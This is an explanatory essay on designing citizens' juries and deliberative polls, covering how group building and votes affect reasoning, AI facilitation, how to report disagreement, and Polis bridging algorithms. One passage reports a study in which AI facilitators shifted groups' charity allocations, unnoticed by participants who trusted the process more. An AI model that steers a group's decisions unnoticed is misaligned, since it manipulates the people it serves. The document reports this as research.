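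Group building seemed to matter most on complex issues. Niemeyer and colleagues scored complexity by the breadth of the remit, the technical content and the geographical scale, so a national jury on AI would score near the top. When there was little group building, greater complexity went with smaller gains. This pattern disappeared only somewhere above level 4 of group building, where the Uppsala forum is the only case, so the evidence that group building helps is stronger than the evidence that it can fully overcome complexity.

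Forums expected to have more influence on policy tended to do better on the DRI when the issue was simple and worse when it was among the most complex. These differences were significant only between the forums with the most and the least expected influence. Longer forums did not do better overall, and participants' education, age and gender made little difference.

One climate forum suggests why influence might do harm. When decision-makers attended, the firmest climate sceptics began to act strategically, then left once they saw they would not prevail. The forum's DRI improved after they left. Before counting that as a success, an organiser should ask what the remaining members lost. Any forum that reports a gain should also report who left and what they thought.

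In 2025, researchers added three Swiss mini-publics to these 19 forums, bringing the total to 22 forums and 427 participants. The average gain in DRI was 0.89 standard deviations, nearly as large as the typical spread of scores among participants. Fourteen forums had statistically significant gains and one had a statistically significant decline. The other five gains and two declines could be due to chance.

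To explain this variation, the researchers looked for combinations of features that went with large gains or with their absence. They found four.

| Participants | Other features of the forum | Change in DRI |
|---|---|---|
| Lay citizens | Simple issue, high expected influence | Large gain |
| Lay citizens | At least three days, strong group building, no vote, low expected influence | Large gain |
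| Stakeholders | High expected influence | No clear gain, or a decline |
| Either | Under three days, a vote, no group building, low expected influence | No clear gain, or a decline |

The last row links expecting a vote with worse reasoning, but none of the 22 forums combined a vote with group building, so the vote's effect cannot be separated from the effect of skipping that preparation. The researchers lean towards the vote as the cause. They suggest that a coming vote turns members into partisans who pick a side and stop explaining it, as happened when a short forum in Valsamoggia, Italy, improvised a vote. But the bad results came from short forums, whereas the Australian health jury voted after 18 days of reading, questioning and drafting.

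The finding about stakeholders is weaker still, because only two forums were made up of stakeholders. In one, members of support groups for genetic conditions discussed biobanks in Australia, and in the other, government agencies and landowners discussed forests in New Mexico. The method counted a combination as established even if only one forum showed it. People with a direct interest may plausibly bargain when the result will bind them, but these two cases are little evidence about a jury in which a few benefit claimants sit among other citizens, and they are no reason to leave claimants out.

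Nobody assigned these designs at random. An organiser who spends a morning on norms may also hire better facilitators and choose better witnesses, and any of these could produce the gain. Each study also used its own questionnaire, so scores from different forums are not strictly comparable. The Uppsala project is more convincing because it included a control group that answered the same questions without deliberating. The control group's DRI did not improve, while DRI rose in a forum whose members received only a briefing and rose further in the forum with the most group building. But the project had only one group of each kind, and one talkative or unusually thoughtful member can affect a group's result.

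The evidence is good enough to justify spending an hour or two on norms, which is easy to do and unlikely to do harm, but it is too weak to justify a rule against voting. A large forum could test how expecting a vote affects discussion by telling a random half of its tables on the first day that they will vote on the last day, while giving every table the same preparation.

### Signs that a discussion is failing

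When judging whether someone is dominating the discussion, it is more useful to track who contributes new reasons than who speaks longest. A claimant describing how she lost her benefits may need ten minutes, and cutting her off to equalise the time would be a mistake. If the same two people have given all the new reasons, the facilitator can go round the table, or give everyone a minute to write before anyone speaks.

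Conformity is harder to see because it looks like progress. Niemeyer and colleagues point out that it should normally lower the DRI, since people agree on what to do while still believing different things. If they conformed in their beliefs as well, the index would rise. The researchers think this did not happen in their forums, partly because participants answered in private and pairs who went on disagreeing also became more consistent. As a rough check, when everyone seems to favour an option, a facilitator can ask each member to write privately on a card whether they support it and why. Blank cards and half-hearted reasons mean that the group agreed too soon.

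Polarisation, in Sunstein's sense, happens when people who already lean one way talk together and end up leaning further that way. Suppose a table's average support for the welfare system is 4 out of 10 before the discussion and 2 afterwards. One explanation is that a group leaning against the system produces mostly arguments against it, so each member hears several new reasons for the view she already held. Another is that members compare themselves with the group and adjust their views to fit in. The facilitator should therefore watch which side the new arguments support. Movement to an extreme does not by itself show a problem, because the arguments may be good. The Bloomfield jurors ended at one end of the range, but they had started out leaning the other way.

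Facilitators can steer a group without anyone noticing, including themselves. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three chat for five minutes about how to divide a real donation budget among three charities. In the larger of two experiments, each of 225 groups held one discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarised and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons. Neither AI significantly increased agreement, but both changed where some of the money went. Compared with having no facilitator, people gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising AI and 5.5 points less with the one that stepped in.

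The transcripts suggest that the AI gave one member's unusual proposal more weight by repeating it. A person who writes some remarks on a flip chart and forgets others could do the same. The researchers had not planned the analysis of separate charities, so someone should repeat it. Still, it supports leaving the restating to participants.

The participants' feedback did not help detect this, because they trusted the process more when an AI was facilitating. Many also said the AI made sure everyone was heard, although people's numbers of turns were no more equal than before. Organisers who want to know whether a facilitator is fair therefore need records as well as satisfaction surveys. They can also rotate facilitators between tables and check whether one facilitator's tables keep reaching the same conclusion.

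Some discussions keep producing new considerations that interest everyone, but after two days the group has a long list and has not ruled out any option. The Brussels jury on electricity rationing ended with principles that could not all be satisfied in a serious shortage. A facilitator can put such a conflict to the group as a case by asking, "If the office can afford either faster payments or a human hearing for everyone it refuses, which should it pay for first?"

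### The case for a deadline

A group that doesn't have to decide anything can favour speed, accuracy, low costs and a personal hearing all at once. Having to decide makes members say what they would give up, which often reveals disagreement that open-ended conversation had hidden. People may also prepare more carefully when someone will act on their conclusions. This is the conventional view among researchers, and the forums on simple issues fit it. However, 19 of the 22 forums appear in both analyses, so the analyses do not independently confirm each other.

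Delay suits the people who like the present system, because the welfare office keeps using it while the jury talks. Anyone who expects to lose the argument has a reason to ask for another session.

When a group has to reach a decision, its members can feel pressure to agree. In 2004, a citizens' assembly in British Columbia had to write a referendum question on the province's voting system. Towards the end, members came under pressure to join a consensus because a united assembly would have more influence on voters. People who disagree in that situation may keep quiet without having changed their minds.

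Organisers can set a deadline for an answer without requiring everyone to give the same one. They could tell the welfare jurors on the first morning that each will answer privately on the last day, with reasons, and that the report will show any split. They should also set a time for jurors to start narrowing the discussion, since a jury that starts too late will do its hardest thinking in the last hour. The Australian jurors came close to this when they ran short of time for drafting. On a complex issue, it may help to keep officials out of the small-group sessions and tell them the results afterwards.

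### AI as the facilitator

Good facilitators are scarce and expensive, and a large forum needs dozens of them, so organisers have started to automate the work. In the best comparison, described by Herne, Grönlund and colleagues, organisers in Finland randomly assigned 671 people to discussions held in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with an automated one. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the automated platform at Stanford University, report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. An experiment in Nepal produced mostly similar results. According to Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, the automated version was considerably cheaper.

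This is encouraging, but people's opinions can move as far for bad reasons as for good ones. The Stanford software also has a modest role. It queues speakers, limits the length of each turn, privately encourages quiet members to speak and suggests pre-vetted arguments that the group has not yet discussed. It doesn't summarise or take a position, and a human supervisor deals with complaints. Gelauff and colleagues admit that they have not managed to reproduce online the friendships that people form over coffee and meals, which may matter given the evidence on group building.

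Other researchers have given AI a more active role. *Consensus or Diversity?*, a 2026 experiment by Xia, Wang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, compared an AI that looked for common ground with one that introduced missing views. Sixteen master's students, in four groups of four, discussed two Dutch climate policies, one making homeowners improve their buildings' energy performance and the other expanding offshore wind power. Each group had one AI for the first policy and the other for the second. Every two and a half minutes, the chat paused for the AI to post a message.

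The consensus-seeking AI summarised areas of agreement and suggested compromises. The diversity-seeking AI used fictional characters based on a survey of more than 12,000 people. It picked a character whose outlook was absent from the chat, explained what the group had missed and argued the point with evidence.

Most groups' average opinion became more moderate with the diversity-seeking AI. With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, most clearly a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy at the start. Students said the diversity-seeking AI helped them understand other people's reasons, but it did not increase their respect or empathy for those people. They found the consensus-seeking AI better at identifying common ground.

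Xia and colleagues studied sixteen students, too few to settle much, and call their findings descriptive. They ran no session without AI, so nobody knows how the groups would have moved on their own. More moderate views are also a questionable measure of success, because an AI that always argues against the majority will probably pull it towards the middle, whether or not the majority has the better case. There is more support for the simpler claim that software can bring in arguments a group has missed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two randomised chatroom experiments in which a bot did this even when participants knew it was AI.

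Two larger experiments used hidden-profile tasks, in which members must pool what they separately know to find the best option. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five each chose a city to host a sporting event. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 47% of groups with a human facilitator and 39% of groups with none. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the study did not test trained ones. Groups with the AI did not choose better, however. The best city was picked by 23% of them and by 31% of groups without a facilitator, a difference that could be due to chance.

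*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. In the study, 138 groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates. Without help, 32.6% of groups agreed on the right one, and with an AI facilitator 56.5% did. The AI, which did not have the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group agreed quickly. It was a newer model than the one in the earlier experiment, it challenged early agreement, and it posted only when it judged that a message would help, rather than every 90 seconds. Any of these differences might explain why it did better.

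The same AI made groups more likely to be unanimous, and members sent about 60% more messages agreeing with a choice. More agreement is welcome in a task with a right answer, where participants earned a bonus for agreeing on it. On the welfare jury, an AI that made jurors more unanimous might hide the disagreement they were supposed to examine.

Another objection concerns AI's effect on the participants. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) argues that deliberation trains abilities that a democracy needs, and that AI should leave people better at them. It lists seven: reflecting on one's own views, reasoning about evidence, dialogue, openness to emotion and conflict, working towards a shared judgement, imagining alternatives, and facilitating. The test is whether people can still do these things without the AI, as people who have trained on an abacus can still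 do arithmetic without one.

DemocracyNext (DemNext), an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, applies this test to particular tools in its full paper, *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* Transcription and translation pass easily. A first summary is acceptable if participants then correct it. But DemNext opposes software that softens harsh remarks before anyone hears them, because learning to cope with conflict is part of the exercise. It also opposes having AI sort the group's ideas into themes, work that one facilitator called "the heart of the process". It objects similarly to AI that drafts group statements, though Tessler and Evans (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, see promise in that use.

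DemNext approves of AI that points out a neglected perspective, but not of AI characters that replace people with direct experience. Its example of direct experience is the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion, where members heard from people whose lives the law had affected. The Delft experiment used AI in both ways. An invented benefit claimant might raise the same points as a real one, but jurors could not ask her what happened next and expect a true answer.

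DemNext has little direct evidence that AI facilitation weakens these abilities. It says it often has to reason about likely effects because researchers have not tested the tools. It cites a study in which people who had ten minutes of AI help did worse at mathematics and reading comprehension once it was taken away, but they were working alone. Protecting jurors' abilities may also conflict with the interests of people affected by their recommendation. A benefit claimant, for example, has more at stake in a good recommendation than in the jurors' civic education. If AI helped the jurors reach a better recommendation that they understood, refusing that help to protect their skills would be hard to justify to her. DemNext accepts that this case has no single answer.

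Its argument also applies to human facilitators. A facilitator who manages every exchange leaves the group as dependent on her as it would be on software, so a good one gradually hands the work over to the group. By the second day, members of the welfare jury could be asking each other for reasons and enforcing the norms they wrote. AI can help without taking over if it privately tells the facilitator who has not spoken and which of the jurors' written arguments nobody has answered. She can then decide whether a silent juror needs encouragement or is still thinking.

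## Writing a result that includes both agreement and disagreement

Most of the people who act on the welfare jury's report won't have heard its discussions. If the report leaves out a proposal, they can't tell whether nobody thought of it, the jury rejected it, or it fell one vote short.

Organisers can choose among several forms of result, and a good report usually combines two or three.

| Form | What a decision-maker learns | What may be missing |
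|---|---|---|
| Unanimous recommendation | Nobody objected to this wording | Whatever members cut to win the last vote |
| Supermajority vote | Support was wide | Proposals below the threshold, and the reasons of those who voted no |
| Recommendation with conditions | What members would need before they accept a system | Whether they think any real system qualifies |
| Minority report | The dissenters' case in their own words | How much of that case the majority accepts |
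| Recorded persistent disagreement | The numbers and reasons on each side | A recommendation |
| Distribution of opinion | How many people hold each view, before and after discussion | A compromise that members might have drafted together |

A minority report is a statement by participants who do not support the majority's conclusion, and organisers publish the two together. The dissenters write it themselves, so they need time in the schedule and the same drafting help as everyone else. The majority can point out factual errors but should not edit the argument. The minority report should open with the number of participants who support it, because three determined members can easily write something more forceful than the other 27 did. Signing it should be optional.

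Disagreement is persistent if it remains after participants have examined each other's reasons. Organisers record it by setting out both sides together, which suits a question that has divided the group about evenly.

### Two proposals and an 80% threshold

Suppose the welfare jury has 30 members and a proposal needs 24 votes, or 80%, to pass. The notice proposal would require the office to tell claimants when AI has helped decide their claim. It passes with 27 votes. The hearing proposal would require a staff member to hear each claimant before the office uses AI to refuse a claim. It fails, with 18 votes for and 12 against.

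A report that lists only what passed leaves out the hearing proposal, although 60% of the jury supported it. The opposite proposal, that the office may refuse claims without a hearing, would also have failed, with at most 12 votes. A reader who sees neither proposal cannot tell which one most jurors preferred.

A high threshold has advantages. Swapping a few jurors for other volunteers would probably not overturn a recommendation that 27 of 30 support, and supporters who need 24 votes have to listen to their opponents and amend the text. But a high threshold also favours the office's current practice. If the office already refuses claims without hearings, the 12 prevail over the 18. This bias is easier to defend when a change would be dangerous or hard to reverse than when the current practice is itself in dispute.

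The jury can keep its threshold and still preserve the hearing proposal. Each juror writes down a main reason when voting, the organisers group the reasons, and the jurors check the grouping. The entry in the report might then look like this.

| | The hearing proposal |
|---|---|
| Vote | 18 for, 12 against, no abstentions (24 needed) |
| Reasons for | 11 jurors: claimants know things that are missing from the file. 7 jurors: the office owes people a hearing even when its decision is correct |
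| Reasons against | 6 jurors: hearings would delay everyone's money. 6 jurors: a hearing is too weak, and AI should play no part in refusals |
| What might change votes | 4 of the 6 worried about delay would accept hearings if the office hired enough staff to prevent it |
| What both sides accept | Speed and a fair hearing are both legitimate aims |

An official who saw only "18 to 12", without the reasons, could assume the 12 thought claimants needed less protection, when half of them wanted more. If those six would still prefer a hearing to nothing, 24 jurors want at least a hearing, which is exactly enough to pass. The facilitator can check by asking the jurors to vote on another question: "If the office does use AI to refuse claims, should a person hear the claimant first?"

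The table also shows that better staffing alone would not win the original proposal enough support, since it would add four votes and bring the total only to 22. Seven supporters would still want hearings even if the system never made a mistake, so better error figures would not change their minds.

Collecting reasons for every vote takes time. A jury with dozens of proposals could collect them only for proposals that fail but get at least a third of the votes, and publish only the vote counts for the rest.

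### Snohomish County

In spring 2026, Snohomish County, in the Seattle metropolitan area, held a citizens' assembly on how its government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes 40 randomly selected residents who approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, but fewer than 40 people took part in the vote. According to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written with a company that runs a government purchasing marketplace, 32 people came on the first day and 29 helped form the final recommendations.

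KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that members voted anonymously on their phones and that a proposal needed at least 80% support to pass. The members recommended, among other things, that humans always make final decisions, that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and that a new oversight board include independent experts, residents and county employees.

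The organisers kept proposals with more than 50% but less than 80% support in the final report, under the label "broad support". Including them is much better than leaving them out, but if all 29 people voted, the label covers anything from 15 to 23 votes. The report should therefore give the number of votes beside each proposal. Accounts differ on how many proposals fell into this group. KNKX reports several dozen, but there were probably fewer if the total was "more than 50".

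One of them was that the county should use AI to help its employees but not to replace a whole department or class of job. It got 79%, which would be 23 of 29 votes, one short of the threshold. Jessica Rhodes, who had joined the assembly because she was "very against AI", told KNKX that the proposal caused a lot of debate. She said the difficulty was cost, because an employer could not justify keeping every worker while also paying for a system that does their jobs. An official who knew only her general attitude to AI would probably not have guessed that explanation.

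The one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is "the best solution" after weighing factors such as the scale of the problem and accountability. Supporters and opponents of AI can both vote for this, as they can for the Australian jurors' conditions. The proposal about jobs gives the county a much clearer instruction, and it failed. A decision-maker who works down the list from the highest vote will start with some of the least specific advice.

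Members also disagreed about what error rate to allow. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an audited error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. A report could record that members agreed there should be a limit, and then list how many favoured each figure. If the drafters had to find one sentence that everyone would sign, they would be tempted to write something vague like "an acceptable error rate".

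The organisers showed the running count on a big screen during the vote. That makes the process open, but people who vote late can see how the vote is going. Hiding the count until everyone has voted would prevent this and have no downside.

Rhodes and a few others also wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, and she felt that facilitators kept steering them back to the remit. The group wrote its own environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to put them in a separate appendix. The appendix resembles a minority report, except that these members objected to the limits of the question rather than to a conclusion. An appendix is a sensible place for such proposals as long as readers can see that the full assembly did not debate them. But these members got one by giving up their free time and pressing for it, and a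 shyer group might have done neither, so organisers could offer the option on the first day.

### A record of disagreement in British Columbia

The most useful model for a written record comes from a deliberation held in Vancouver in April 2018. Members of the public spent two weekends discussing how researchers should get access to linked data (Teng, Bentley and colleagues, 2019, *Sharing linked data sets for research*). Linked data combines records that different organisations hold about the same people, such as hospital and school records. Officials called data stewards decide who may use it.

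When the discussion began to converge, the facilitator helped participants draft a statement, and they edited it together. They then voted yes, no or abstain, and the facilitator asked for their reasons after each count. On the last day, people could change their votes. Of the 28 people who started, 23 remained at the end. The group produced 19 statements, which Teng and colleagues deliberately do not call recommendations because many did not have everyone's support.

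| Statement (shortened) | Yes | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent party should review the science in each proposal | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| An independent ethics committee should check that benefits outweigh harms | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| A company that funds research should not help to produce or review it | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| A governing body should investigate breaches, set penalties and hear appeals | 8 | 7 | 8 |
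| An independent party should check results against the study's original purpose | 6 | 17 | 0 |

The vote on the ethics committee shows why the reasons matter. Nobody voted against it, but eight people abstained. They believed an ethics review already existed, and some worried that another procedure would slow research down. The organisers had asked people to ignore current practice when they voted, but not everyone did. Without the reasons, a reader might conclude that a third of the group had doubts about ethics reviews.

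Abstentions also make any threshold ambiguous. Seven of the 19 statements pass if 80% of everyone present must vote yes, but 14 pass if abstentions are excluded. Support for the statement about companies changes the most, from 39% to 100%. Organisers should choose the rule before the vote. They can also split the abstain option into "I have no view", "this already happens" and "I object to the wording", which mean very different things to an official.

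Seventeen of the 23 rejected the check on a study's original purpose. Some thought peer review already did this job, and others thought the check might restrict academic freedom. A clear rejection is useful to a government considering such a rule, but it would not appear in a list of approved recommendations.

Anyone can check the organisers' summary against the published counts. Near the end of their article, Teng and colleagues write that participants found transparency insufficient as a way to involve the public. Yet 16 of the 23 participants had voted for a statement that it was sufficient, while one voted against and six abstained. Some of those seven thought that standard was too low, so the summary fits the minority better than the majority.

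The article lists reasons without the number of people who held each one, so readers can't tell whether one person or eight raised an objection. It also cannot include the reasons of people who left. The organisers had made a particular effort to recruit Indigenous participants, because their communities have distinct norms about data, but illness and work led all but one, who identified as Métis, to leave. The group unanimously agreed that researchers have responsibilities to vulnerable populations, but it had only one Indigenous participant left to help say what those responsibilities are to Indigenous people.

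### Reporting opinions without a joint statement

A deliberative poll avoids arguments about wording and thresholds because participants never have to agree on a text. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has used the method for several questions about AI. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions. The lab compared their answers with those of control groups.

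AI companies have used the method too. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a November 2025 poll of 503 people in India and the United States about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta and the lab ran the poll with companies including Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere. Stanford announced another forum, with more companies, for later in 2026.

An average shift in opinion, like the rise in support for AI in the lab's public-sector poll, is the least informative part of the result. A company or legislature needs the report to include several other things.

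The report should show how many people changed their answers in each direction, because the totals can hide this. Suppose 50 of 100 people support a rule both before and after the discussion. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or 20 people moved each way because they heard arguments that were new to them. A small table of first answers against final answers would show which. The report should also compare these changes with those in the control group.

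The size of the group also affects how much a split can show. If the 52 Coloradans were a simple random sample, the margin of error on a share near half would be about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the national group of 202. A split of 57% to 43% among the Coloradans would therefore be good evidence that informed people can take either side, but weak evidence about which side most of the state would take after deliberating.

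Participants in a poll can only choose among the answers on the questionnaire. If 60% of them don't want an AI agent to spend money without asking, the company still has to find out whether a spending limit would satisfy them. A jury could have written that limit into a recommendation. Poll organizers can partly make up for the fixed answers by asking participants what would change their answer and publishing what they write.

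### What to do with a divided result

South Korea's national health insurer has held 16 deliberation workshops since 2012. Lee (2026), in *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops*, examines two of them and doubts that their results were of much use to policymakers. Each brought 30 people together for one day, with about two hours of information and two hours of debate. Their results took the form of a series of surveys, as in a deliberative poll.

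One workshop asked whether families should pay anything towards a child's hospital care. Opposition to making it completely free rose from 23% to 63% over the day. At the end, between a quarter and a third (Lee gives both figures) still wanted free care. The other workshop asked whether the insurer should cover traditional herbal medicine. About 55% said yes and 31% said no, and discussion did not change these shares.

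Lee asks what an official should do with numbers like these, and whether 55% counts as public support. Supporters of herbal medicine pointed out that many Koreans use it and that only qualified practitioners prescribe it. Opponents worried about its cost and said that its safety and effectiveness were uncertain. Lee sees no obvious way to reconcile these views fairly. Better evidence would help, but gathering it would take time and money, and many older patients who already trust the medicine would consider it redundant.

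The other answers from the same workshop offer more guidance than the headline vote. About 80% of participants agreed to limit any coverage to certain diseases. Only 55% favoured coverage, so at least about a quarter accepted the limit without favouring coverage. More than half wanted patients to pay 50% to 80% of the price, compared with 30% for conventional drugs. Majority support for coverage is reasonably compatible with a majority giving it low priority, though Lee finds the combination confusing. An insurer could cover herbal medicine for a few diseases, charge patients a high share, collect safety data and set a date to reconsider.

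The answers about children can be read in a similar way. Some people supported a 5% charge only because they expected poor families and seriously ill children to be exempt. By the end, 77% favoured free care for certain serious diseases and a 5% charge for everything else. An exemption for poor families would meet a condition set by some of the majority and answer one of the minority's main objections. It would not satisfy those who wanted free care in order to raise the birth rate, and the insurer would have to tell them so.

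Still, the workshops don't support strong conclusions. Four hours is very little time, and Lee found no sign that participants had considered how families would behave under different charges. He also suspects that poorer members may have been ashamed to say that 5% was too much for them, though he has no direct evidence. The official documents do not explain why support for the 5% arrangement rose to 77%. In the herbal workshop, participants heard from one expert, whose doctorate was in traditional Korean medicine. Lee also objects that asking about percentages is a poor way to find out how people rank fairness and efficiency, and he is right that a vote for 5% does not reveal that ranking.

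If the vote on hearings is divided, the welfare office's managers have several sensible options. If the main objection is delay, they can try hearings in one branch for six months and measure the delay. They could also let each claimant choose between a quick decision and a hearing, depending on whether they care more about speed or explanation. This works only if one person's hearing does not delay another person's payment. If the jurors disagree about whether the office owes people a hearing at all, testing hearings won't settle it, and the managers have to decide and say which argument they accepted. They shouldn't use the vote to set the share of claimants who get a hearing, such as giving hearings to 60% of claimants because 60% of the votes were in favor.

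### When sponsors pick what suits them

A result that includes both agreement and disagreement is easy to exploit, because people can quote only the part that suits them. An insurer that wants to cover herbal medicine can truthfully announce that most citizens support it. If the insurer wants to save money, it can announce, also truthfully, that most citizens think patients should pay at least half. A single agreed recommendation seems harder to misrepresent, which is a serious argument for pressing participants to reach one.

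The concern has a basis in experience. *The reported impact of public involvement in biobanks* (Luna Puerta, Kendall and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 41 studies of public involvement in collections of tissue and health data. Most of the studies described practical benefits, such as better consent forms and more people willing to donate samples. Few published accounts described its effect on how biobanks were governed. Some critics cited in the review call such exercises a way of "engineering consent" and say they lend legitimacy to conclusions the sponsor had already reached.

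In South Korea, the insurer wrote and approved the survey questions and shared most of the results with its policy committee, which did not have to follow them. The official documents are not public, and Lee needed the insurer's permission to study them, so no outsider could have noticed a selective quotation.

Companies can start selecting among opinions through the questions they ask. One guiding question for the 2025 forum was where users see the most value in AI agents. Stanford's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* reports that an earlier Meta forum asked how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users". Both are natural questions for a company designing a product, but someone who thinks an agent should wait for instructions has to challenge Meta's question before she can answer it. Stanford describes the industry forum as a way for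 companies to develop products "responsive to public opinion". That is a reasonable aim, but it lets each company decide which opinions to respond to.

Requiring consensus would not prevent any of this. A sponsor can pick from 35 agreed recommendations as easily as from divided ones, and if the agreed wording is vague, the sponsor can decide what it means. A full record at least lets others see what the sponsor left out, and it is most useful if the organisers publish it when they give it to the sponsor.

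Sponsors can also commit in advance to how they will respond to the votes. Before the welfare jury meets, the office could announce that it will adopt any proposal that gets at least 24 of the 30 votes or explain publicly why not, and that it will reply in writing to any proposal that gets at least 10. It then couldn't decide, after seeing the votes, that 60% is a mandate for one proposal and a failure for another.

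Promising to answer the jury could make its reasoning worse. Weak evidence suggests that forums that expected more influence tended to reason less well on the most complex issues. But a promise to answer the jury seems less likely to make jurors act like campaigners than a promise to obey it.

Requiring officials to answer a mini-public's recommendations, rather than adopt them, also leaves the decision with people voters can remove. Lee cites the political theorist Cristina Lafont, who argues that members of a mini-public come to think more like experts as they learn, and so stop reflecting what the wider public wants. If she is right, officials should not simply do what 30 well-informed people tell them, but they can still owe those people an explanation.

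Snohomish County made a commitment of this kind. Its council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly. HeraldNet reported in January 2026, in *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, that the council was expected to state which proposals it did and didn't plan to implement, and why. The assembly's members were due to present their report on 8 July. Days later, Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council had recognised their work.

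Jared Mead, one of the two councilmembers who sponsored the project, told Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, that the council probably could not adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away. Some assembly members worried that it would. The council can reject proposals and still keep its promise if it explains each rejection. It should do this for the "broad support" list as well as the 35.

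An answer needs enough detail for someone to argue with it. The welfare office could write: "Eighteen jurors wanted a hearing before any refusal. We will not introduce one this year, because we estimate that it would add three weeks to every claim. Six jurors shared that concern. We will test hearings in one branch and publish the delays in March." The eighteen jurors can check the estimate and, in March, ask for the figures. A reply such as "We welcome the jury's valuable input on hearings" would give them nothing to check. An AI company could answer a poll in the same way. It would list the findings that divided participants most and say what it will change in the product, what it won't, and whose objection it is overruling.

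## Combining the views of large numbers of people with software

A welfare office can explain its decision to 30 jurors in a room and hear what they think, but it needs software to combine the comments of 5,000 claimants. Software can find statements that opposing groups both support, write one statement for everybody, choose a set of statements that covers the main views, or map which values people consider wiser. These methods preserve very different amounts of disagreement, so the organiser's choice of tool determines how much of it people will see.

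### How Polis finds bridging statements

Polis is open-source software that governments, campaigners and AI companies use to consult people online. The organisers start with short statements, such as "Claimants should be able to refuse a decision by AI". Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to each other. Taiwan used Polis when it was deciding how to regulate Uber. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations, which typically had 332 participants and 128 statements.

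The software turns the votes into a ranking in four steps.

1. It makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty, and it fills each one with the average vote on that statement.
2. It reduces the many columns to two, using a technique called principal component analysis. Each participant becomes a point on a map, near the people who voted in similar ways.
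3. It divides the points into between two and five groups.
4. It estimates how much support each statement has in each group and multiplies the estimates together.

A statement that ranks near the top is a bridging statement, one supported within each of several groups that otherwise disagree. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, gives the formula for estimating a group's support. If *V* people in the group vote on a statement and *A* of them agree, the estimate is (*A* + 1) / (*V* + 2). The added 1 and 2 matter mainly when there are few votes. A single vote in favour gives an estimate of 0.67 instead of 1, and no votes gives 0.5.

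Suppose the software has divided 100 participants into a group of 80 and a group of 20, and everyone has voted on two statements.

| | Supporters among the 80 | Supporters among the 20 | Overall support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| Statement Y | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

X would win an ordinary vote, but Y easily wins on Polis. The Computational Democracy Project intended this, because it wanted even one small group to be able to keep a statement from scoring well by uniting against it.

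The protection depends on how the software draws the groups. If it had divided the same 100 people into two groups of 50, each with 40 supporters of X and 35 of Y, X would lead by 0.62 to 0.48, even though nobody's vote had changed. The groups are also less reliable than they look on the map. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that principal component analysis is not meant for yes-or-no data. Polis always reports at least two groups, so it will split even a public that mostly agrees.

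Gelauff could not reproduce the groups that Polis reported. The software recalculates them as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, and the published data omit those earlier results. When he calculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. He doesn't claim that his numbers are better, but a reported split of the public into two camps may partly result from how the software calculates groups. He sensibly advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed.

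Most participants also see only some of the statements. Where organisers let the list grow long, the typical participant voted on 15% of the statements available to her, and the software filled in her missing votes with averages. The software is designed to show well-liked statements more often. After ten votes, a statement that everybody supports has 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that everybody rejects. An objection that the first few voters dislike may therefore never reach the people who would have agreed with it. A bug switched this prioritisation off between March 2025 and July 2026.

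Remesh, another platform, usually works with groups that the organisers name in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. It ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, show that this rule and Polis's can favour different statements. Suppose 60 people support a statement, in a population made up of a group of 70 and a group of 30. Remesh's rule gives the highest score if 42 supporters are in the large group and 18 in the small one, which is 60% of each. Polis's rule, ignoring the small numbers it adds, multiplies the two groups' shares of support. It gives the highest score if 30 supporters are in each group, which is 43% of the large group and all of the small one, because 0.43 × 1 is more than 0.6 × 0.6.

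Neither rule is obviously right. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) used the lowest-support rule and acknowledges that this rule captures only a narrow notion of consensus, because the group that agrees least determines the score, however small that group is.

Blair and colleagues prefer to divide participants in many ways rather than rely on a single set of groups. To score a statement X, they take every other statement in turn, separate the people who support it from those who don't, and check how well X does in both groups. Then they average the results. In one version, two supporters of X add more to its score the more they disagree about other statements. The resulting rankings were more robust to missing votes than Polis's, which matters when most of the possible votes were never cast.

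### The Habermas Machine

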